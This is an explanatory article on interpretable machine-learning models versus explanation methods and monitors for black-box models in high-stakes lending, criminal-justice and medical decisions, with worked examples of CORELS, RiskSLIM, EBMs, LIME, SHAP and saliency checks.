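# Explaining and monitoring black-box models versus building interpretable ones for high-stakes decisions

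## What the two approaches are

Machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones, help people decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis or a treatment. People who rely on such a model need to know why it gave an output and when that output is wrong. There are two main ways to meet this need. The first is to keep a *black box*, a model whose workings people cannot follow, and add a *wrapper*, a separate layer that leaves the model unchanged. The wrapper may be an *explanation method*, a procedure that describes which inputs drove an output, or a *monitor*, a check that flags, blocks or reroutes outputs that appear unreliable or harmful. The second is to use an *interpretable model*, one restricted in form so that people can read how it reaches each output.

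### One loan application in three systems

A homeowner applies for a line of credit secured on the house. Researchers on both sides often work with about 10,000 anonymised applications of this kind from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. According to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), each row holds 23 items from a credit bureau, and the task is to predict whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments in the two years after the account opened. Suppose the bank's model puts this applicant's risk too high, and the bank refuses the application.

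If the bank uses a black box with an explanation method, it runs two programs. The first is a neural network that takes the credit record and outputs a probability of default. Nobody can trace that number back through the network's weights, so a second program takes the network and the record and outputs a short list of reasons. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) describes a credit approval system of this design on the FICO data. The system approves cases with low predicted risk and sends those with high predicted risk to an explanation method called CEM, which produces the reasons for refusal.

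Explanations often give each factor's share of the decision. In a worked example from *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), a card issuer declines anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.25, and the explanation attributes about 60% of one refusal to the age of the applicant's credit history and about 31% to recent credit inquiries. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) also gives a starting point, the average "bad credit" score of 0.3, and lists the contributions that raise one declined applicant's score to 0.68.

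Different people need different explanations of a model. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which presents an IBM toolkit, uses a loan example with a data scientist who must check the model before deployment, a loan officer who makes the final decision, and a customer who wants to know why the bank refused the loan. The toolkit's demonstration offers the customer the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) but suggests an interpretable model for the data scientist, who needs to understand the model's behaviour as a whole.

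Now put a monitor around the same neural network. The network is then the *primary model*, the usual term for a model that a monitor watches. It takes in the same record and gives out the same probability, and the monitor adds a verdict on whether to rely on it. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse a monitor for consumer credit that needs only the primary model's own probability, *p*. It computes the entropy of the prediction,

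H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

which is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 0.5. The lender picks a threshold. Above it, the system either withholds the prediction, so that a loan officer decides unaided, or shows the prediction with a yellow flag. Read as a probability, the score of 0.68 has an entropy of about 0.90, so a lender with a threshold of 0.8 would flag it. A score of 0.95 has an entropy of about 0.29 and goes through without comment. The flag is for the loan officer. It gives the applicant no reason for the refusal.

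Other monitors use more than the primary model's probability. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for commercial software that checks CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. Five separately trained networks analyze each scan, and the monitor reports the percentage that agree with the commercial product. A radiologist sees that percentage beside the product's answer. The monitor needs no access to the product's internals.

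The word "wrapper" has a narrower meaning in this line of work. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues put an "uncertainty wrapper" around small neural networks that classify blood cells in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023). The wrapper estimates how likely each classification is to be wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) points out that the wrapper works with any model because it treats the model as a black box.

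With an interpretable model, the bank runs one program. The model that Chen and colleagues built sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history, computes a risk for each group, and combines the ten into a final probability. For an applicant labelled "Demo 1", it gives a 95.2% risk of default. Delinquency adds the most (1.973 points), followed by length of credit history (1.947). The reasons within those groups are thresholds, such as the applicant's accounts being 48 months old or less on average. The model calculates the risk from these reasons, so there is no second program whose explanations could differ from the calculation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the regulator, the auditor and the affected person as the readers of such models, and all of them can check the same arithmetic.

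A bank can also combine the two approaches. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) studies hybrid models in which a gate sends each case either to an interpretable part or to a black box. Only some applicants then get a decision whose reasoning they can follow, and the share who do may differ between demographic groups.

### Explaining is not monitoring

An explanation method shows why a model produced an output, while a monitor assesses whether anyone should trust it. It is easy to have one without the other. Suppose the credit bureau has put a stranger's debt on our homeowner's file. An explanation method may correctly report that the debt drove the refusal, but the refusal is still a mistake. If the monitor raises a yellow flag, the loan officer learns that the score may be unreliable, but not which of the 23 inputs made it high.

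*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) takes this separation as its thesis. The two can still inform each other. For example, one of the signals the paper's monitor uses is how far the model's explanations have drifted since an earlier period.

The dispute over black boxes often treats the two questions as one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) defends explanation methods partly on the ground that they help clinicians follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which is a monitor's job. Some of the critics it answers object that an account of how a model reached its output is no reason to believe the output. Users confuse the two questions as well. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which people accepted a model's output more readily when it came with an explanation,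 whether or not the output was correct. So evidence that explanations mislead people is not in itself evidence against monitors, and a good monitor does not fulfill a duty to give reasons.

### What makes a model a black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any person to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A neural network whose weights anyone can download is a black box only because it is complicated. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, seems to be one only because it is secret. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it if the owner published it. FICO discloses a little more about its credit score.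 Payment history counts for 35%, amounts owed for 30%, and three smaller categories for the rest, but the actual calculation is private.

The distinction between secret and complicated models matters because they need different remedies. Publishing a model ends its secrecy but does not make a complicated model easier to understand. Outsiders at least know which variables go into a complicated public model, whereas they may not even be able to submit test cases to a secret one. Owners of secret models also have a motive to make them complicated, because competitors can easily reverse-engineer simple ones. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* adds another source of opacity, the reader's lack of technical training, which education can reduce.

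Rudin describes interpretability as a spectrum. At one end are models in which a person can see how all the variables act together. At the other are models with a single light constraint, for example that predicted risk must never fall as the number of missed payments rises. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once, so a list of rules must be short to be understood as a whole. Individual decisions made with a long list may still be easy to understand. If a lender's model refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, a refused applicant needs to see only the one that applied, such as a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent accounts.

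What counts as readable also depends on the field. Short rules suit *tabular data*, meaning data in rows and named columns, such as a credit file or a table of laboratory results. They don't work for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin and colleagues have worked on networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as the typical head of a given species. In some fields, there may be no readable substitute. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that large language models have removed the choice between the two approaches in many domains, because a decision tree cannot do what a language model does.

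### Counting errors

Comparisons of the two approaches use a few standard measures. Suppose a model scores 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 100 would default, and the lender predicts default for every applicant who scores above some cut-off.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts default | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Model predicts repayment | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

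*Sensitivity* is the share of defaulters that the model correctly identifies (80 of 100, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of good borrowers that it correctly clears (720 of 900, also 80%). *Positive predictive value* is the share of predicted defaulters who would default (80 of 260, or about 31%). So a model that is right about 80% of each group is wrong about more than two thirds of the people it marks as bad risks. The lender loses money on the 20 missed defaulters (false negatives), and the 180 good borrowers wrongly marked as bad risks (false positives) lose access to credit.

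Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Roughly half the borrowers in the FICO data default. If half of 1,000 applicants defaulted, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 400 correct predictions of default and 100 false ones, which would raise the positive predictive value to 80%. The positive predictive value in one population is therefore a poor guide to its value in another. The same measures apply to a monitor, but its "positive" cases are the primary model's mistakes.

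All three measures change when the lender moves the cut-off, but the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The loan model of Chen and colleagues has an AUC of 0.806, so given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it gives the defaulter the higher risk about 81% of the time. Because AUC measures only ranking, halving every borrower's predicted probability of default would leave it unchanged, even though the predictions would then badly understate the risk.

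### The dispute, and what makes a decision high-stakes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. She holds that an explanation of a black box can never fully match what the model computes, and that an interpretable model of about equal accuracy usually exists.

*Putting explainable AI in context* and *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* both report the opposing view in medicine, that a model may need no explanation if careful testing has shown it to be accurate and reliable. Where people still want reasons or warnings, a wrapper around the black box can supply them without reducing its accuracy.

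Both positions depend on what is at stake. Banks also use models to target advertising and to trade, and Chen and colleagues note that nobody has to justify those decisions to the people they affect. But a loan decision can determine whether someone buys a house or starts a business, and a later apology does not make up for losing the house. The applicant may also have a right to object. Leonelli calls a decision contestable when the affected person can examine the reasoning behind it, find a specific point of disagreement and challenge it there. The law often provides part of what this requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports, for example, that the Reserve Bank of India requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal in writing.

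High-stakes errors can also stay hidden. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analysed 390,644 applications that the American online lender LendingClub received in 2012. The lender approved 53,367 of them, and 8,644 of those loans ended in default. It refused the other 337,277, and nobody can know how many of those applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. In the table above, a bank that refuses everyone in the top row never learns that its 260 refusals split into 80 and 180, so it cannot calculate its sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value. Lenders try to fill the gap with "reject inference", which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved, often by extrapolating from accepted ones. The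 estimate is less reliable the more the two groups differ, and the bank refused one group because its model scored them differently.

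## How interpretable models are built and read

A person can apply a rule list by eye, a scoring system by adding a few small numbers, and an additive model by reading one curve for each input. Each family restricts the form a model can take, and most of the technical work is finding an accurate model within that restriction.

### Rule lists

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first condition that holds decides the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe an algorithm called CORELS that learns such lists from data. They applied it to the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict whether each person would face a new criminal charge within two years. One of the lists that CORELS found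 reads, in full:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

So a 19-year-old man with a clean record counts as a likely reoffender, and a 40-year-old with two prior offences does not.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

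R = ℓ + λK,

where ℓ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules (not counting the final default), and λ is a small penalty that the analyst sets. With λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worth having only if it lowers the training error by more than half a percentage point, or about 31 of the 6,217 people in each training set. A higher λ gives shorter lists.

Finding the minimum is hard because so many lists are possible. The Broward data gave 122 candidate conditions, which make about 25 billion lists of five rules. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. Older methods for building decision trees avoid the problem by choosing the best next condition at each step and never revisiting earlier choices. Rudin objects that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.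 When the result is poor, it is also hard to tell whether the search failed or the model was too restricted to fit the data.

CORELS uses branch and bound to skip most of the search. It builds lists one rule at a time and remembers the best list so far. For each unfinished list it computes a floor for R, which is the error on the people its rules already cover, plus λ for each rule. Later rules apply only to people whom the earlier ones missed, so they cannot bring R below that floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best list so far has R = 0.35, and that an unfinished list of two rules already gets 34.5% of all cases wrong. Its floor is 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355, so CORELS discards it, along with the millions of longer lists that begin the same way.

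CORELS also shrinks the search by keeping only the better of two unfinished lists that contain the same conditions in a different order. It raises the floor on error by counting people who have identical records but different outcomes, since any model must get some of them wrong. Without this last step, the Broward search was still far from complete after two hours, but with all the shortcuts it took about 36 seconds.

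The analyst ends up with a proof that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower R on the training data. The proof does not cover conditions outside the 122, other kinds of model, or performance on new cases. The objective also treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, which a court or a lender may not accept.

COMPAS draws on more than 130 questions, including how often the person has moved house in the past year and whether a parent ever went to prison. On test cases, the CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between test sets. About 46% of the people reoffended, so always predicting "no" would be right 54% of the time. The comparison is not entirely even, because CORELS was trained on records from the same county and the researchers had to reduce COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes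 or a no. Still, on these data, COMPAS's long questionnaire gave it no measurable advantage over lists that used age, sex and prior offences.

The extra questions also create more chances for data-entry errors. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain at least one error. If errors are independent, about 73% of surveys with 130 answers will contain one, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

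Readable models can still be unfair. Angelino and colleagues found that CORELS and COMPAS both wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for black defendants than for white ones. The CORELS lists do not use race, so a reader can look for the cause in the inputs they do use. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants. People may disagree about whether a court should accept that difference, but the list at least lets them argue about specific rules.

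### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives points for each risk factor and converts the total into a risk. Doctors use many of them, including CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. An 80-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke scores 4, which corresponds to a risk of 8.5%. A panel of experts chose the factors and the points.

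Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, developed a method called RiskSLIM that learns such scores from data. It chooses the points *b*₁, …, *b*ₚ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero bⱼ).

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the value of input *j* for person *i*, and *y*ᵢ is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. Every *b*ⱼ must be a small whole number, for example between −10 and 10. The first part of the formula is the logistic loss, which grows as scores fall for people who had the outcome or rise for those who did not. The second part adds a penalty of λ for each input with nonzero points. A total score *s*, including a constant, converts to a risk of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

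Fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its weights to whole numbers is a shortcut that can discard useful risk factors. In an invented example, three risk factors each have a weight of 0.4. All three round to zero, so a patient with all of them loses 1.2 points, enough to more than triple the odds. Ustun and Rudin warn that rounding can damage calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, in ways that are difficult to fix afterwards.

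Choosing whole numbers directly is much harder. With 20 inputs and 21 permitted values for each, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ combinations. RiskSLIM makes the search manageable by replacing the curved loss with a set of flat surfaces that lie beneath it and are quick to compute. It finds a promising combination under this approximation, computes the true loss there, and adds another flat surface to tighten the fit. Earlier algorithms of this type solved the whole-number problem again after each addition, and each round took exponentially longer than the last. Ustun and Rudin's version adds the surfaces during a single branch-and-bound search. In their experiments, it consistently trained scores in minutes.

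Like CORELS, RiskSLIM can prove that its answer is the best available. Suppose a hospital wants a score with no more than five items. If the best possible five-item score performs badly, the team knows that the algorithm didn't miss a better one and that the limit is too strict. Ustun and Rudin used this approach with Massachusetts General Hospital to develop a score that predicts seizures in intensive care.

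### Additive models

Rule lists and scoring systems usually cut a continuous input such as age into a few ranges. An *additive model* gives it a curve instead:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ).

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of yes. b₀ is the baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for input *j*. The function g converts a probability *p* into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the terms can add up to any number while the probability stays between 0 and 1. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

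The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed, learns its curves from boosted trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes the procedure. The algorithm takes one input, say age, and fits a shallow decision tree that uses only age to correct the model's current errors. It adds the tree's output to the age curve, moves on to the next input, and cycles through all the inputs many times. Because each tree uses a single input, the age trees add up to one step-shaped curve that anyone can plot. The algorithm repeats this on different subsamples of the data and averages the results. To make a prediction, the finished model looks up one number per input and adds them.

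Some effects depend on two inputs together, so an EBM can also include pair terms, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader sees as a heat map. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used an additive model of this kind to predict deaths from pneumonia. Their algorithm first fits the single-input curves, then ranks every possible pair by how much of the remaining error each explains. The pneumonia model kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One of them combines age and cancer. Risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, perhaps because they have had the disease since childhood.

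The following table works through one prediction for an imaginary pneumonia patient. All the contributions are invented.

| Term | Contribution | Running total (log-odds) | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 | −3.0 | 5% |
| Age | +0.9 | −2.1 | 11% |
| Blood urea | +0.6 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Asthma | −0.4 | −1.9 | 13% |

The final risk is 1/(1 + e^1.9), or 13%. The contributions are exact in log-odds, but the effect of each on the probability depends on the sum of the other terms. The −0.4 contribution lowers this patient's risk by five percentage points, from 18% to 13%. For a patient whose other terms summed to −4.6, it would lower the risk from about 1.0% to 0.7%.

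### What the pneumonia model learned about asthma

Anyone with medical training would notice that the asthma term in the table has the wrong sign. Asthma is a lung disease, so it should make pneumonia more dangerous. The real model had the same flaw, and the problem was about twenty years old when Caruana and colleagues described it.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another team in the project had trained a rule-based system, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

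The rule described the data correctly. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model's predictions were therefore reasonable for patients who received the usual care, but the hospital needed to know who would die if sent home. If it had used these predictions to decide whom to admit, it could have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

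The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients or removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about similar errors they had not found. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safer than they were. The researchers decided the network was too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

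Caruana and colleagues later trained their additive model on data from the same project, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and the asthma pattern appeared again. They describe two repairs. An analyst can delete the asthma term, which raises the predicted risk in the invented example from 13% to 18%, or an expert can redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. A redrawn value of +0.4 would give a risk of 25% in the example. Every term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions as a whole.

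Both repairs require someone to supply the right value from medical knowledge, because the records hold little evidence about asthma patients who went without intensive care. Deleting the term is also different from removing asthma from the inputs and retraining the model. In a retrained model, a correlated input such as chronic lung disease could take over part of the asthma effect, which would keep the error in the model.

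The other curves showed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently the people who prepared the data had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

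This is good evidence that readable models help experts find errors, but weaker evidence that experts find all of them. The asthma curve attracted attention because it contradicted what doctors know. A wrong curve that matched their expectations could easily go unnoticed.

### Where readability breaks down

An interpretable model can have too many terms to read in full. The pneumonia model has 56, few enough for a doctor to look through in one sitting. Caruana and colleagues also built a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs for each of 195,901 training patients. It has 4,456 terms. Rather than present the whole model, they showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Those contributions are exact, and they report that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. But the asthma problem was caught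 by reading the whole model. With thousands of terms, an equally dangerous curve may go unnoticed until it affects someone.

**Correlated inputs.** When two inputs carry nearly the same information, the data don't determine how to divide the credit between them. If two blood tests always rise and fall together, a model that gives +0.8 to the first and nothing to the second makes the same predictions as one that gives +0.4 to each, or +1.2 to the first and −0.4 to the second. A reader of the last model would conclude that a high result on the second test is good news. Liyanage and Thayasivam note that the EBM reduces the effects of such correlations by cycling through inputs one at a time. This tends to spread the credit more evenly, but an even split still doesn't show how much either test matters on its own.

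The readmission model gave one real patient a 93% chance of being readmitted. The four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays ever (40), in the last 12 months (19), in the last 6 months (10) and in the last 3 months (4). Every stay in the shortest period also counts in the three longer ones. Together the four terms add about 1.1 to the log-odds, which roughly triples the odds. Their total is more informative than any one of them, because removing one count and retraining the model could change the curves for the others.

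**Opaque inputs.** People can't fully understand a model unless they understand its inputs. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a credit score below 620. The rule is simple, but the score comes from a secret formula, so a refused applicant learns very little. The same problem arises when a hospital feeds the output of an image-reading neural network into a short scoring system. Anyone can check the scoring system's arithmetic, but the important judgement happens earlier, inside the network. Even ordinary inputs need some explanation, as the heart rates of zero show.

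A curve shows how the model's prediction changes with an input, but readers can easily mistake it for what would happen to a patient if the input changed. The asthma term is the clearest example, because read this way it would mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia. The readmission model links high doses of certain cancer drugs to a high risk of readmission, but patients receive those doses because they are seriously ill, and stopping the drugs would not keep them out of the hospital.

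Small details can lead to the same mistake. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They also list other possible explanations, including chance patterns in the training data and correlations with unmeasured inputs. Readers cannot tell from the model alone which explanation is right. Angelino and colleagues similarly consider the lists CORELS produces unsuitable for making policy, because the lists are not causal models.

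### Computing and expert time

Restrictions on a model's form usually make training slower. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, measured this across 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets, and call the extra training time an "interpretability tax". An algorithm that searches for the best possible small decision tree took about 100 times as long as one that builds an ordinary tree step by step, but its trees were much smaller and about as accurate. More flexible methods, including EBMs, needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as simpler ones. The study compared interpretable methods with each other, so these figures do not show how much slower an interpretable model is than a black box.

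Training times are often modest in absolute terms. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained EBMs with default settings in 22 seconds on a small heart-disease dataset and in just under eight minutes on a large set of card transactions. On an income dataset, better settings cut the time from 240 seconds to 26 with no loss of AUC. But in 2015, the readmission model took two to three days to train on ten computers.

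The time an exact search takes depends heavily on how complex a model the analyst allows. On a set of police stop-and-frisk records from New York, CORELS finished in 0.6 seconds with a complexity penalty (λ) of 0.04, in 70 seconds with 0.01 and in about 27 minutes with 0.0025. The best lists had two rules at the highest penalty and six to ten at the lowest. CORELS usually finds the best list early and spends most of its time proving that no other list is better, so an analyst who doesn't need the proof can stop sooner.

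Expert time is harder to reduce. Experts have to decide what counts as readable in their field, prepare meaningful inputs, and investigate curves that look wrong. Additive models save some of this work. Medical experts in the pneumonia project had divided age by hand into ten ranges for the logistic regression, from 18–39 to 89 and over, and had done the same for every other continuous input. An additive model learns the shape of each curve from the data, and when Caruana and colleagues gave theirs the hand-made ranges instead of the continuous values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The experts' work then comes mostly after training, when they read the curves and decide which to trust.

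Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, the effort of building an interpretable model costs less than a flawed model would. She concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models. For them, a black box is much easier to produce, particularly if the data are clean and complete.

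## How explanations of a black box are computed and how faithful they are

A bank without the staff to build an interpretable model can still download an explanation method and run it on its existing black box. LIME and SHAP score how much each input contributed to one prediction. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would reverse the prediction, and a saliency map marks the parts of an image that affected it. All of these methods produce an explanation for any prediction, but judging the explanation's *faithfulness*, or how closely it matches what the model computes, is much harder.

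### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It relies on the hope that even a very complicated model behaves simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain why a classifier labelled a newsgroup post as being about atheism, LIME works in four steps:

1. It makes thousands of copies of the post and deletes random words from each.
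2. It runs the black box on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of a few words.

The weights of the linear model are the explanation. For an image, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

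Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where *f* is the black box, the sum runs over the altered copies *z*, and Ω penalises complexity, for example by forbidding more than ten words. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how far the "neighbourhood" extends.

LIME can help people find serious errors in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and was right on 94% of held-out posts. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test posts had the same pattern, so the test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

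Whoever runs the method must also choose σ, the distance measure and the number of copies, and a reader does not see these choices. A second run also draws different copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces the resulting uncertainty to LIME's sampling and fitting steps. If the black box curves sharply even close to the case, no linear model will describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

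### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's weights need not add up to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which divides the output exactly. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and a starting value. With *M* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

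φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that does not contain *i*, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of input orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. So φᵢ is the change in the output when input *i* becomes known, averaged over all orderings of the inputs.

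Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only way to divide a model's output among its inputs that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, and an absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, that input's contribution must not fall.

The 23 inputs in the FICO data form about 8.4 million sets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample, although a fast exact algorithm exists for models made of decision trees. Most models also cannot run with some of their inputs blank. v(S) should be the average output over cases that share the known values, but most software fills the blanks from other people's records, as if the inputs were independent. This can create impossible cases. For a readmission model like the one in the previous section, it could produce a patient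 with four hospital stays in the past three months and none in the past year. The explanation then depends partly on the model's output for these impossible patients.

### The baseline a reader may never see

SHAP measures contributions from a starting point, or baseline, and the choice can change the answer completely. Suppose a lender's risk score is

f = 10·x₁·x₂ + 2·x₁,

where x₁ is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and x₂ is 1 if the applicant's credit cards are near their limits. An applicant with both problems scores 12. With only two inputs there are two orderings, so each contribution is the average of two numbers.

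| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 2 |
| Missed payment, added first | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Missed payment, added second | 12 − 0 = 12 | 12 − 12 = 0 |
| **Contribution of missed payment** | **7** | **0** |
| Card balances, added first | 0 − 0 = 0 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| Card balances, added second | 12 − 2 = 10 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| **Contribution of card balances** | **5** | **10** |

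The model, the applicant and the score of 12 are the same in both columns. The left column compares the applicant with a borrower who has neither problem. The right column compares the applicant with a borrower who has also missed a payment, so it attributes zero points of the difference to the missed payment. Both are correct, but a refused applicant who sees only the right column would conclude that the missed payment did not matter, even though the score would have been 0 without it.

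Using the average borrower as the baseline still requires choosing which records to average. If half the lender's records look like (0, 0) and half like (1, 0), the contributions become 3.5 and 7.5, and they would change again if the lender used records from a different year. An applicant who reads that high card balances were the main reason for refusal cannot know that another reasonable baseline would have put the missed payment first.

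### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a case close to the applicant's own that would have had a different outcome, instead of listing contributions. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank. A lender turns her down and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. The explanation is exactly true of the model, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered application.

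Suppose she acts on the explanation by finding a job that pays $55,000, saving $5,000 a year, and reapplying at 34. She is assuming that the higher income will not hurt her, that being two years older will not matter, and that a balance of $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000. The explanation guarantees none of this. Günther and colleagues illustrate the risk with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Its boundary between acceptance and refusal can be so jagged that an applicant who moves a little past the recommended point is refused again.

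One proposal is for lenders to attach an "explanation card" to the advice they give applicants, stating the limits of that advice. In an example from German credit data, the card advises an applicant to raise their savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that any larger amount would also work as long as they do not open a checking account, but that a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the result. The model in this example is a decision tree, so anyone can read these limits off its branches. Finding them for a large neural network may be much harder.

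### Saliency maps and the tests of 2018

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its effect on the model's score for a label such as "junco", a small bird. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps are often noisy, and researchers have devised many variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The blank image serves as a baseline, which SHAP also needs. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network.

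Developers often judged these maps by whether they looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests instead. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. This removes what the network learned about birds, so its maps should change. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

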